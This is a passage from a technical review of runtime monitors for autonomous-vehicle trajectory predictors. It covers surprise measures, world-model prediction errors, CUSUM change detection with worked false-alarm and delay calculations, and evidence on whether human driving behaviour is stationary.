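The chi-square assumption can hold well. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) tests a related residual on an aircraft that locates the runway by camera. On ordinary images the scores closely matched the theoretical curve, and deliberately wrong predictions stood out from them. The assumption is less suited to road users, who have choices, than to a runway, whose shape is known and fixed. A single Gaussian fitted to the T-junction forecast would be centred straight ahead, so a car that drove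 into the wall would get the lowest score.

### Bayesian surprise

An observation can be improbable and still tell the vehicle nothing about what a driver intends. Bayesian surprise measures how much an observation changes a set of beliefs. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, from the beliefs before the observation to the beliefs after it:

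$$B(y)=\sum_M P(M\mid y)\ln\frac{P(M\mid y)}{P(M)}$$

Each $M$ is a hypothesis, such as "this driver will wait". Suppose the vehicle assigns a probability of 90% to "this driver will wait" and 10% to "this driver will go". The other car then creeps forward, which 10% of waiting drivers do and 90% of those about to go. Each hypothesis now has a probability of 50%. The surprise is 1.71 and the Bayesian surprise is 0.51. If instead the tracker loses the car for a moment, which happens 1% of the time under either hypothesis, the surprise is higher, at 4.61, but the Bayesian surprise is zero because the probabilities don't change.

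*A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (2022) compares ten measures from neuroscience and psychology and makes the same distinction. It groups surprisal with the measures of how unlikely an observation was, and Bayesian surprise with the measures of information gained.

### The Waymo study

*Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström, 2023) applied both measures to real traffic, using a Waymo predictor that outputs a mixture of Gaussians over each road user's future position. One measure compared what a vehicle did with the forecast made one second earlier. The other, Bayesian surprise, compared two forecasts of the same future moment, made two seconds apart.

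Both measures had practical problems. Surprisal applies to discrete outcomes, so the researchers had to divide positions into bins. The score then depends on the bin size, and it stays above zero even when the most likely outcome occurs. Bayesian surprise is rarely zero either, because newer forecasts are usually more precise, even when they only confirm the old ones.

Their replacement for surprisal, Residual Information, compares the outcome with the most likely one:

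$$R(y)=\ln\frac{\max_{y'}q(y')}{q(y)}$$

Subtracting the surprise of the most likely outcome from the surprise of the actual outcome gives a score that needs no bins and is zero when the most likely outcome occurs. For a single Gaussian, it equals half the normalised squared residual. However, it doesn't fully correct for vague forecasts. If a forecast gives one outcome a 20% probability and eighty others 1% each, then 80% of the time the score is 3.0, although nothing odd has happened. Surprise minus entropy would be only 0.6 in those cases.

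Their replacement for Bayesian surprise, Antithesis, counts only outcomes that have become more likely and were previously unexpected:

$$A=\int_C p_{\text{new}}(y)\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y)}{p_{\text{old}}(y)}\,dy$$

The region $C$ contains the outcomes whose surprise under the old forecast exceeds that forecast's entropy and whose probability has risen. Suppose that in the left turn, new evidence raises the probability of "hold speed" from 85% to 99%. Bayesian surprise is then about 0.12, but Antithesis is zero because the evidence only confirmed the most likely outcome. If the evidence instead raises "accelerate" from 3% to 60%, Antithesis is about 1.8.

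Dinparastdjadid and colleagues demonstrated the four measures on two recorded events. In one, a car suddenly cut in front of another. In the other, a car braked to a stop in the middle of a right turn, and the driver behind had to respond. They expected peaks at about 5 and 5.5 seconds into the recordings. Antithesis was zero more often than Bayesian surprise. When they shortened the gap between the old and new forecasts, the peaks were lower and started later. Changing how far ahead the two forecasts looked had no consistent effect.

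The researchers chose both events because they contained a surprising manoeuvre, so the study gives no hit rate or false-alarm rate. They also didn't compare the scores with what drivers reported feeling, or connect them to a planner. The study shows convincingly that a production-grade predictor can supply the necessary probabilities, but it doesn't establish whether a threshold on any of the four scores would make a usable alarm.

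### Waiting for the outcome

A monitor can't calculate the average error of a six-second forecast until six seconds have passed. In the left turn, the accelerating car reaches the crossing point before then, so the score for the forecast made at the start comes too late.

Scoring only the first half-second of each forecast is much faster. But in that time, a car accelerating at 2 metres per second squared gets only 0.25 metres ahead of its forecast, which is easy to mistake for measurement noise. Each new forecast starts from the car's latest position and speed, so the half-second error stays at about 0.25 metres no matter how long the car accelerates.

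Wrongly predicted intentions are even harder to detect this way. In the 2022 Cruise collision, the Cruise vehicle predicted that an oncoming car would turn right, but the car went straight. Until the car reaches the corner, the two paths differ only in how much it brakes. Comparing old and new forecasts doesn't solve this if the predictor keeps forecasting the turn, because the forecasts agree until the car visibly misses it.

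Errors late in the forecast horizon are more revealing than the average error. When *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* made small changes to the observed tracks, the final error rose proportionally more than the average error in all six combinations of predictor and dataset it tested. In the clearest case, on the ApolloScape recordings of city traffic, the average error rose from 1.68 to 4.15 metres and the final error from 2.11 to 8.73 metres.

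A monitor can avoid most of the wait by storing old forecasts and scoring each new position against all of them. At ten forecasts a second, it has to keep 60 per road user. The forecast made at the start of the left turn is 1 metre wrong after one second and 4 metres wrong after two, and the monitor can use those errors immediately. Each age of forecast needs its own threshold because older forecasts are less certain. The 60 scores for one position also overlap heavily, so they aren't 60 independent pieces of evidence.

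The change-detection papers instead average the error over the whole horizon, and their reported delays leave out the wait for that horizon to pass. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* uses horizons of 6, 12 and 25 frames for its three datasets. Its fastest test needed 3 observations on ApolloScape, but the last of those errors can't be computed until 6 frames later. On a continuous drive, the alarm could therefore come about 9 frames after the change, or perhaps a little sooner, because forecasts made just before the change also cover some of the time after it.

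Guo and Su claim that their 2025 monitor adds only one time step beyond the "inherent detection delay", but its forecast errors can't be computed until the rest of the track is observed. In *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026), they note that errors become observable as the true paths are revealed. Their formula for the error at step $t$ uses positions up to $t+L$, where $L$ is the forecast length, but the delay they report doesn't include those $L$ steps. The published delays therefore understate how long a vehicle would wait for a detection, though they are still useful for comparing tests that use the same errors.

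*Forecasting the Past* (2026) avoids the wait differently. It hides the latest part of a track the vehicle has already observed, has the predictor forecast that part from the earlier positions, and calculates the loss, which measures how badly the forecast fits. The score is the gradient of the loss, which describes how the network's parameters would have to change to reduce the loss. On a driving dataset built to study distribution shift, this raised the AUROC from 0.56 to 0.71, which is a clear improvement but still far from a reliable alarm.

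Scoring one error at a time did no better in Guo and Su's 2026 comparison. A baseline using the negative log-likelihood of each error had an AUROC of 0.71 on motorways, 0.64 in mixed city traffic and 0.58 in dense city traffic. At 95% detection, its false-alarm rates were 62%, 71% and 78%. In their earlier tests, the same kind of baseline was near chance, at 0.48 and 0.53. The shifts were deliberately subtle, moving tracks by about half a metre on average in the 2026 tests, and the baseline scored the size of each error, not the probability a predictor had given the outcome. So these results don't rule out surprise as an input, but they are a good reason to add up scores over time.

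### Scoring a world model's predictions

A trajectory predictor covers only the road users that the vehicle tracks. A world model is a network that learns to predict the next observation, or a compact representation of it, usually from recent observations and the vehicle's own actions. A monitor can compare each prediction with the next observation, so it can produce its first score after one step, without object labels.

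*World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) traces the use of such errors to a 2006 proposal by Silva and colleagues, and cites a more recent conceptual study of driving by Bogdoll and colleagues. The argument for applying the score to a planner is that the planner and the world model learned from the same data. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) explicitly assumes that where the world model predicts badly, the robot's control policy is probably uncertain too. A fixed threshold was enough for its robots because the error stayed nearly constant in normal operation. The assumption is weaker for a planner trained separately from the world model.

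Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, tested the idea in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Their world model predicts its next internal state from its history, then updates that state with the new sensor data. The Bayesian surprise is the divergence between the two:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,q(z_t\mid h_t,x_t)\;\big\|\;p(z_t\mid h_t)\,\big]$$

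where $z_t$ is the internal state, $h_t$ the history and $x_t$ the sensor data. The researchers corrupted the sensors with noise, glare, blocked views and delays, and surprise rose with the intensity of the noise. Their method then selects the combination of sensors that gives the lowest surprise. In a stop-sign task it kept the simulated car's reward high as up to five sensors failed, though at least one sensor always worked. The tests measured driving reward, so they don't show how well surprise would perform as an alarm.

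Two driving papers use similar errors for other purposes. *Zero-Label Driving Scenario Complexity Detection via Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2026) uses the error in predicting a learned representation to find complex scenes without human labels, and checks the result against scenario tags. *EditWM* (2026) is a planner whose world model first forecasts how the scene would normally evolve. When a car cuts in, this forecast leaves some changes in the scene unexplained, and a second component corrects the forecast for them. The paper uses these unexplained changes to improve planning, though they could in principle also trigger an alarm.

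The representation includes appearance as well as motion, which is a serious difficulty. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) tests world models on simulated control tasks. In one comparison, on a task called PushT, changing the colours while every object stayed where it was raised one model's error by 0.050 above its normal level. Giving the model the opposite of the action actually taken raised it by only 0.003. For a second model, the increases were 0.017 and 0.003. The order reversed when the researchers compared total errors instead, because moving scenes already had higher errors than static ones. These weren't driving tasks, but a monitor with the same weakness could raise an alarm at sunset and miss a car braking unusually hard.

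Comparing each score with scores from normal operation helps with the baseline problem. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026), a robotics framework, divides the prediction error by the model's predicted standard deviation, then measures how far the result is from the results for a set of normal runs. A lighting change absent from those runs could still produce a high score.

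### Vague forecasts, sensor glitches and harmless oddities

Suppose a predictor gives a car's position a standard deviation of 20 metres in every direction, and the car swerves 3 metres into the vehicle's path. The normalised squared residual is 0.02, far below any useful threshold. Raw surprise doesn't help either, because it is high for every outcome, at 7.8 nats or more when the density is per square metre. If the car normally stays within a metre or so of its forecast, a monitor can detect that the forecasts are too vague from a long run of normalised squared residuals near zero, when they should average 2. But if the situation really is that uncertain, the forecast is correct and there is no error to detect. The planner then needs the forecast's entropy as a warning that the forecast barely narrows down where the car will be.

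A single sensor glitch produces the opposite result. With the earlier standard deviations of 1 and 0.3 metres, one reading that puts a car 20 metres too far along the road scores about 200 nats, enough to outweigh everything else. Designers can limit the score by including the chance of a faulty reading in the forecast. If they allow for one reading in 1,000 to fall anywhere in an area of 1,000 square metres, no position in that area can score more than 13.8 nats. The cap also limits the evidence from a real emergency, so the monitor may need a second reading before it reacts.

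Checking sensors against each other can separate some glitches from real events. Zollicoffer and colleagues' method does this by dropping the sensors that produce high surprise. But if only one camera can see a child step into the road, that camera will also produce high surprise, and the method might discard the one correct observation.

Finally, if a driver in the next lane swerves 0.9 metres away from the vehicle for no visible reason, the normalised squared residual is 9, the same as if the driver had swerved 0.9 metres towards it. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues give similar examples, such as an unexpected stop on a parallel road, and leave filtering out irrelevant events to later work. To identify traffic conflicts, they suggest requiring both surprise and closeness. That would exclude the stop on the parallel road but not the swerve, so the monitor would also have to check whether the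 movement affects the planned path.

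## Change points and the cumulative sum test

A sensor glitch or a rare event can cause one large error. A long run of slightly large errors is harder to explain that way, even if no single error would trigger an alarm. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) traces the study of such runs to factory quality control, where Shewhart plotted measurements and raised an alarm when one fell outside fixed limits. In 1954 Page proposed the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which adds up evidence from past measurements as well as the current one and so detects small changes much sooner.

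### The quickest-detection problem

Let $e_t$ be the prediction error at time step $t$. During ordinary driving, each error is an independent draw from a probability density $f$. From an unknown change point $\nu$ onwards, the errors come from a different density $g$. A test processes the errors one at a time and raises an alarm at time $\tau$.

A test that raises alarms readily has short delays and many false alarms, so a fair comparison has to fix one of the two. In 1971 Lorden fixed the mean time to false alarm and asked which test then has the smallest worst-case average delay:

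$$\text{minimise}\;\; \sup_{\nu\ge 1}\,\operatorname{ess\,sup}\;\mathbb{E}_\nu\big[(\tau-\nu)^+\mid e_1,\dots,e_{\nu-1}\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\infty[\tau]\ge M$$

The subscript on $\mathbb{E}$ is the time of the change, and $\infty$ means that no change happens. $M$ is the shortest acceptable mean time to false alarm. The delay is an average over the errors after the change, calculated for the worst-case change time and the worst-case errors before the change.

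Lorden constrains the mean time to a false alarm because the probability of a false alarm before the change is undefined unless we specify how likely a change is at each moment, as Bayesian change-point methods do. Veeravalli and Banerjee concede that Lorden's definition of delay is somewhat pessimistic. Pollak's milder definition averages over the errors before the change, but both definitions give the same delay for CUSUM.

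### How CUSUM adds up evidence

Suppose first that a change, if there was one, happened at a known step $k$. The evidence for it is the logarithm of how much more probable the errors are under "changed at $k$" than under "no change". Errors before $k$ are equally probable either way and cancel, which leaves

$$\sum_{i=k}^{t}\ln\frac{g(e_i)}{f(e_i)}$$

Since $k$ is unknown, CUSUM uses whichever $k$ makes this sum largest, or zero if every choice gives a negative sum. The software doesn't have to store past errors to find it, because the result follows from the previous value:

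$$W_t=\max\left(0,\;W_{t-1}+\ln\frac{g(e_t)}{f(e_t)}\right),\qquad W_0=0$$

The alarm comes when $W_t$ reaches a threshold $b$.

Before the change, errors tend to be more probable under $f$, so each one lowers the sum by an average of $D(f\|g)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $f$ to $g$. After the change, each error raises the sum by an average of $D(g\|f)$. Without the reset at zero, hours of ordinary driving would delay the detection of a later change. If ten errors a second each lowered the sum by 0.5, it would reach −18,000 after an hour. If the errors then started adding 0.5 each, the sum would take another hour to return to zero.

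The reset keeps $W$ from falling below zero, and a positive $W$ is already closer to the alarm threshold, so the delay is longest when $W$ is zero at the time of the change. Since $W$ starts at zero, researchers can measure this worst-case delay by simulating a change at the first step.

Lorden proved that CUSUM comes close to the shortest possible delay when the required time between false alarms is long. Moustakides showed in 1986 that no other test with the same mean time to false alarm has a shorter worst-case delay. Both results assume independent errors and known densities.

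### Delays in seconds and metres

Suppose a monitor normalises each error by subtracting the ordinary mean and dividing by the ordinary standard deviation. Ordinary errors then follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the change raises the mean to 1. For these two densities the evidence from one error is simply $e_t-\tfrac12$. In this invented run, the change comes at step 4:

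| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | −0.3 | 0.9 | −1.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Evidence | −0.8 | 0.4 | −1.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| $W$ | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 3.4 |

The threshold $b$ can be chosen from the acceptable rate of false alarms. Each time $W$ leaves zero during ordinary driving, the chance that it reaches $b$ before returning to zero is at most $e^{-b}$, so a false alarm takes at least $e^b$ such excursions on average. Each excursion lasts at least one sample, so the mean time to a false alarm is at least $e^b$ samples. At ten samples a second, an hour is 36,000 samples, so a threshold of $\ln 36{,}000\approx10.5$ limits false alarms to at most one an hour on average.

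The delay is roughly the threshold divided by the average evidence per sample after the change:

$$\text{delay}\approx\frac{b}{D(g\|f)}=\frac{10.5}{0.5}=21\text{ samples}$$

That is 2.1 seconds, during which a car moving at 15 metres per second travels 31 metres. The table also covers a stricter limit on false alarms, and a vehicle that runs a separate test for each of 30 road users. In that second case the limit applies to all the tests together, so each test may cause only a thirtieth of the allowed false alarms.

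| False alarms allowed | Road users | Threshold | Delay | Distance at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One an hour | 1 | 10.5 | 2.1 s | 31 m |
| One an hour | 30 | 13.9 | 2.8 s | 42 m |
| One in 1,000 hours | 1 | 17.4 | 3.5 s | 52 m |
| One in 1,000 hours | 30 | 20.8 | 4.2 s | 62 m |

Reducing false alarms by a factor of 1,000 delays detection by only 1.4 seconds, because the threshold grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. Shewhart's method is much slower. It would need a threshold of about 4.0 standard deviations to average one false alarm an hour. After the change, an error that large occurs about once in 800 samples, so the alarm would take 82 seconds.

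The threshold is also somewhat higher than necessary. Under a standard approximation for normal errors, the mean time to false alarm at a threshold of 10.5 is closer to six hours than to one. A threshold of about 8.6 would give an average of one false alarm an hour and shorten the detection delay to 1.8 seconds.

The size of the change affects the delay much more. For a shift of $\mu$ standard deviations the divergence is $\mu^2/2$, so halving the shift quadruples the delay. With one false alarm an hour, a shift of half a standard deviation takes 8.4 seconds to detect, and a shift of two standard deviations takes half a second.

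If all 30 road users start behaving differently at once, as they might when the vehicle enters an unfamiliar city, separate tests fail to combine the evidence. A single test on the summed evidence would gain 15 per sample and could raise an alarm almost immediately. But if only one driver changes, the other 29 pull the sum down and the test never reaches its threshold. Detecting both cases would require both kinds of test.

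Even 2.1 seconds is too late for a decision like the left turn, so CUSUM is mainly useful for making the planner more careful afterwards.

### Tests on recorded traffic

Tongfei Guo, Taposh Banerjee, Rui Liu and Lili Su applied CUSUM to real prediction errors in *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*. They used two predictors, GRIP++ and FQA. GRIP++, which won a 2019 forecasting competition, represents nearby road users as a graph, while FQA uses an attention mechanism to model how road users interact. They randomly chose 2,500 scenes from each of three datasets, ApolloScape (city traffic), NGSIM (two American motorways) and nuScenes (Boston and Singapore), and created shifted scenes by slightly moving one point of a vehicle's observed track.

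A mixture of two normal distributions fitted both the ordinary and the shifted errors fairly well. The researchers compared three versions of CUSUM, which use different amounts of information about $f$ and $g$, with two common alternatives. The Z-score test compares each error with a moving average of recent ones. The chi-square test adds up squared differences between the two densities over a window. The delays below are for GRIP++ on ApolloScape, with average displacement error as the input and the same mean time to false alarm for every test. The last column converts the delays from frames to seconds, at ApolloScape's rate of two frames a second.

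| Test | What it uses | Delay in samples | Delay in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM Mix | Full mixtures for $f$ and $g$ | 3 | 1.5 |
| CUSUM Sinmix | Full mixture for $f$, mean and variance of $g$ | 5 | 2.5 |
| CUSUM Single | Means and variances of $f$ and $g$ | 8 | 4.0 |
| Z-score | Recent errors | 15 | 7.5 |
| Chi-square | Both densities, over a window | 50 | 25 |

The ranking makes sense because more accurate densities give more evidence per sample, while the Z-score test's moving average gradually adjusts to the shift the test is meant to detect. Guo and colleagues report the same ranking of the CUSUM versions for both predictors and all three datasets.

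The results look less impressive when the delays are converted to seconds, especially since the published delays exclude the wait for each forecast period to end. On ApolloScape that wait is up to 3 seconds, so even CUSUM Mix could take about 4.5 seconds to detect a change, in which time a car moving at 15 metres per second travels 67 metres. The nuScenes labels also come twice a second, but its 12-frame forecasts would add up to 6 seconds. NGSIM has ten frames a second, which researchers often reduce to five. At those rates, a three-sample delay would last 0.3 or 0.6 seconds, plus 2.5 or 5 seconds for the 25-frame forecast.

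The false-alarm rate behind these delays is hard to recover because the text omits the mean time to false alarm that all five tests shared. For CUSUM Mix in this setting, the evidence after the change averaged 1.98 per sample. Three samples would total about 6, and a threshold of 6 guarantees a mean of only about 400 samples between false alarms, or a little over three minutes. With the same evidence per sample, the delay formula gives 4.5 samples for one false alarm an hour and 8 samples for one in 1,000 hours. These delays, 2.2 and 4 seconds, are still good results, but they exclude the wait for the forecast to play out.

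Guo and colleagues also show a single run with a threshold of 7. The shift began at step 490 and the alarm came at step 504, a delay of 14 samples or 7 seconds. This threshold guarantees a mean time to false alarm of at least $e^7\approx1{,}100$ samples, or about nine minutes at two frames a second. A false alarm every nine minutes would be far too frequent for a vehicle that stops or calls for help at every alarm.

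The published numbers are not entirely consistent. Reaching the threshold of 7 in 14 samples takes about 0.5 of evidence per sample, which is close to the 0.54 reported for CUSUM Single but a quarter of the average reported for CUSUM Mix with the same predictor, dataset and error measure. For FQA on ApolloScape, the paper gives the divergence between shifted and ordinary errors as 0.20 in one place and 1.01 in another. At the same threshold, these values imply delays of 35 and 7 samples.

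A 2026 workshop version of *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* shows a similar run with an alarm at step 507 instead of 504. It reports exactly the same five average delays, although it places the change at step 1,000 instead of step 0. A change at step 0 is the worst case for CUSUM, but it isn't a sensible test of the Z-score method because the moving average would never contain any ordinary errors. The ranking of the CUSUM versions is probably sound, but the exact delays and the size of CUSUM's advantage over the Z-score test are less certain.

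### When the size of the change is unknown

A vehicle can estimate $f$ from the many ordinary errors it collects, but $g$ describes a situation that nobody has recorded. Lorden's 1971 work included a test for this case, which estimates the size of the change from the errors themselves. When false alarms are very rare, its detection delay is nearly as short as if $g$ were known, but it has no simple update rule and has to keep past errors, or at least a window of them.

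Guo and colleagues chose a simpler method. In their data, the shifted errors looked roughly like the ordinary ones moved upwards, so they assume that $g$ is a copy of $f$ moved by a minimum shift $\kappa$:

$$W_t=\max\left(0,\;W_{t-1}+\ln\frac{f(e_t-\kappa)}{f(e_t)}\right)$$

As the false-alarm limit becomes stricter, this test provably approaches the best possible worst-case delay over all shifts of $\kappa$ or more, and over mixtures of such shifts. Designers need only choose $\kappa$, the smallest shift they want to detect, from prior knowledge or from the spread of ordinary errors.

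Choosing too large a $\kappa$ is a serious mistake. If ordinary errors are normal with standard deviation 1 and the true shift is $\eta$, the average evidence per sample after the change is

$$\kappa\left(\eta-\frac{\kappa}{2}\right)$$

This is positive only if $\kappa$ is less than twice the true shift. For a true shift of 2.5:

| Assumed shift $\kappa$ | Average evidence per sample |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 |
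| 1 | 2.0 |
| 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 0 |
| 10 | −25 |

An error of 2.5 is halfway between 0 and 5, so it is as probable with no shift as with a shift of 5. If the assumed shift is 10, the same error is much closer to the ordinary mean of 0 than to 10, so it counts as strong evidence that nothing has changed. The experiment by Guo and colleagues is consistent with this calculation. When the true shift was 2.5, the test detected it with $\kappa=1$ but not with $\kappa=5$ or $\kappa=10$.

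Setting $\kappa$ too low only makes the test slower. At a threshold of 10.5, the delay is 3.4 samples if the assumed shift is correct, 5.2 if it is 1, and 43 if it is 0.1. Designers who are unsure should therefore choose a low $\kappa$, but not an extremely low one. The test tends to miss shifts smaller than half of $\kappa$, which is useful if errors of that size are harmless.

The test also detects only increases. Guo and colleagues tried root-mean-square error as an alternative input, and its average fell after the perturbation in three of the six combinations of predictor and dataset. A test for increases could easily miss those changes.

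### What the false-alarm guarantee depends on

The guarantee that false alarms are at least $e^b$ samples apart on average requires $f$ to be the true density of ordinary errors, but it holds for any choice of $g$. A bad guess about $g$ can therefore make the test slow, or even unable to detect the change, without causing extra false alarms. The guarantee no longer holds if the estimate of $f$ is bad. In the worked example, if ordinary errors average half a standard deviation more than the designers assumed, the evidence averages zero in ordinary driving. $W$ then no longer tends to fall back, and false alarms come about every 14 seconds instead of every hour.

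CUSUM Single runs this risk because it replaces the mixture for $f$ with a single normal distribution. Its average evidence before the change should be negative. For FQA on ApolloScape, Guo and colleagues report an average of only −0.05 per sample in one set of figures, but −0.63 in another table.

An $f$ that is accurate on one kind of road can also be wrong on another. The average displacement error of GRIP++ was 4.35 metres in ordinary NGSIM motorway scenes, slightly more than in the shifted ApolloScape city scenes. The comparison is rough because the forecasts cover different lengths of time. Still, a monitor calibrated on city driving might treat normal motorway driving as a distribution shift. Guo and Su designed their 2025 monitor to allow for several error modes within ordinary driving.

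The guarantee also requires errors to be independent, which they are not in a continuous drive. Two successive average errors over a 25-frame forecast share 24 of the 25 actual positions, and a driver who is slightly faster than forecast now will probably still be so a tenth of a second later. As an extreme case, suppose each error in the worked example stays the same for a full second, so that CUSUM counts the same evidence ten times. A single error of 1.55 standard deviations, which ordinary driving produces 6% of the time, can then take $W$ from zero past 10.5, so false alarms occur at least once every 17 seconds on average.

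Counting each value only once restores the guarantee but leaves only one useful sample a second. Limiting false alarms to one an hour then requires a threshold of 8.2, and the delay rises from 2.1 seconds to about 16. Real errors fall somewhere between this case and full independence. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe Lai's version of CUSUM, which handles dependent errors by using the probability of each error given the ones before it. Its guarantee has the same form, $e^b$, but the designers have to model how the errors depend on each other.

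Guo and colleagues apply the standard theorem, which assumes that errors are independent. This may be close to true if their error sequences combine many randomly chosen scenes. But a monitor on a vehicle follows the same road users from one moment to the next, so its errors are probably correlated, and their false-alarm figures would then be too optimistic for continuous driving.

The last assumption is that the errors change once, abruptly, and stay changed. If heavy rain builds up slowly, the mean error might rise by a tenth of a standard deviation each second. The evidence in the worked example would then still average below zero for the first five seconds, and the alarm would come roughly nine or ten seconds after the rise began. *Modeling and Quickest Detection of a Rapidly Approaching Object* (2023) adapts CUSUM to changes that keep growing by making the expected density depend on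 the time since the change began. This helps only if the designers can predict how the errors will grow.

The test can miss short changes. If a driver behaves unexpectedly for 1.5 seconds and then returns to normal, the 15 shifted errors add only about 7.5 to $W$ on average. That is usually too little to reach a threshold of 10.5, and $W$ then drifts back towards zero.

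## Whether human driving behaviour is stationary

Monitors that test prediction errors for a change rely on two assumptions: that errors in ordinary driving follow a fixed distribution, and that engineers have estimated that distribution from recorded data. If both hold, a run of errors that is improbable under the estimate means that the predictor no longer fits the traffic. CUSUM's false-alarm guarantee also depends on both assumptions. If ordinary errors have no fixed distribution, even an excellent estimate will be wrong for part of the drive.

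Statisticians call a sequence of errors $e_1, e_2, \dots$ stationary if, for any steps $t_1,\dots,t_k$ and any delay $h$,

$$(e_{t_1},\dots,e_{t_k})\;\overset{d}{=}\;(e_{t_1+h},\dots,e_{t_k+h})$$

where the sign means "has the same joint distribution as". Stationary errors can still vary a great deal. If one driver in ten turns off without warning, and that rate never changes, the errors jump at every turn but the sequence is stationary. A monitor only uses the last few seconds or minutes, though, and an hour on a motorway may contain no turns at all. What matters in practice is how quickly conditions change compared with the time over which the monitor collects evidence.

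### From one encounter to several years

Drivers change what they are doing within a single encounter. In *UniTraj*, Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024) converted several public driving datasets to one format and measured how far each vehicle ended up from the position a Kalman filter predicted by extending its current motion. About 24% of the vehicles in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset ended within 10 metres of the predicted position, compared with 42% in nuScenes and 46% in Argoverse 2. The datasets include only selected vehicles, so these aren't rates for everyday traffic.

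Neural predictors anticipate many of these manoeuvres, but their errors still depend on the scene. Feng and colleagues score a forecast by the final error of the closest of six predicted paths, plus a penalty of up to 1 if the predictor gave that path a low probability. The predictor MTR, trained on nuScenes, scored 2.58 on vehicles going straight, 4.85 on left turns and 8.13 on U-turns to the right. On a road where 10% of vehicles turn left and the rest go straight, its average would be 2.8. At a junction where half turn left and half go straight, its average would be 3.7, about a third higher, even though its error on each manoeuvre is unchanged.

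Differences between cities can be larger. Feng and colleagues also trained a predictor called AutoBot on 10,000 samples from one city and tested it in others. They used a single dataset so that differences in recording methods wouldn't distort the comparison.

| Trained in | Tested in Pittsburgh | Tested in Boston | Tested in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
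| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

In each test city, the predictors from elsewhere scored between 23% and 104% worse than the local one. Feng and colleagues attribute the Singapore predictor's poor results abroad to Singapore's driving on the left, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the Boston predictor did worse in Pittsburgh than in Singapore. *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* reports a smaller decline for a standard predictor moved to the Chinese city of Chongqing, where the average error rose by 16.7% for predictions one second ahead and 20.8% for those five seconds ahead.

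Some of this loss probably comes from limited training data, so a cross-city loss doesn't prove that people drive differently in the two cities. In *Beyond Features* (2025), a predictor trained around Stuttgart beat one trained in Sunnyvale, California, even on Sunnyvale test data, because the Stuttgart data were larger and more varied. *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (2026) found that 63,000 scenarios from varied places trained a better world model than 200,000 from a single area.

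An alarm in a new city may well be correct, since the predictor is worse there, but an alarm at a busy junction is false if the errors are as large as the designers expected for junctions. In these figures, the junction raises the score by about 32%, and the Pittsburgh predictor scores 23% worse in Boston than the local predictor does. The comparison is rough because the predictors and datasets differ, but it suggests that error size alone won't distinguish the two cases.

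Changes over years are harder to measure because these experiments vary the place or dataset, not the date. When pandemic lockdowns emptied roads in 2020, speeds rose on many of them. A predictor receives each car's current speed, so faster traffic is mainly a shift in inputs. If errors grow in proportion to speed, traffic that is 10% faster would raise an average error of 1 metre to 1.1 metres. If the error's standard deviation is normally 0.3 metres, this increase is a third of a standard deviation, and a CUSUM designed for a shift of one standard deviation would tend to miss it. Researchers still test monitors on NGSIM, whose motorway recordings date from 2005, long before drivers on those roads could have encountered robotaxis.

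### How people respond to automated vehicles

Drivers and pedestrians may learn to treat automated vehicles differently. In 2018 the urban planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball analysed crossing the road as a game between a pedestrian and a vehicle. To illustrate it with invented payoffs, let crossing be worth 1 to the pedestrian if the vehicle stops and −100 if it doesn't, and let waiting be worth 0. If the vehicle fails to stop with probability $q$, crossing is worth

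$$(1-q)-100q=1-101q$$

which is positive only if $q$ is below about 1%. A pedestrian who thinks that 5% of human drivers won't stop will wait. If an automated vehicle always stops, the pedestrian does better by crossing every time. A predictor trained on how pedestrians behave in front of human drivers would then underestimate how often they step out.

Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, looked for a similar effect among drivers. In 25,906 Waymo recordings, they found 706 cars cutting in front of the Waymo vehicle and 3,172 cutting in front of human-driven cars nearby. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo vehicle and 9.57 metres in front of the human-driven cars. Among cut-ins at similar speeds, the medians were 7.51 and 9.25 metres.

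The effect is modest. With one gap picked at random from each group, the one in front of the Waymo vehicle is shorter about 57% of the time. Gaps under 5 metres were less common in front of the Waymo vehicle (9.1% against 14.4%). Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that Waymo vehicles keep a larger distance from the car ahead, which may make room for cut-ins that drivers wouldn't otherwise attempt.

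Alhuraish and colleagues are less convincing when they infer from the speeds that drivers expect the Waymo vehicle to give way. The cars cutting in were typically 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo vehicle, compared with 3.8 km/h faster than human-driven targets, but a car that is ahead and faster is pulling away, which makes a short gap safer. The distances are also inconsistent, because the median smallest distance during the manoeuvre, 12.1 metres, is larger than the median gap at entry. That is impossible if both are measured from bumper to bumper, as the paper defines them.

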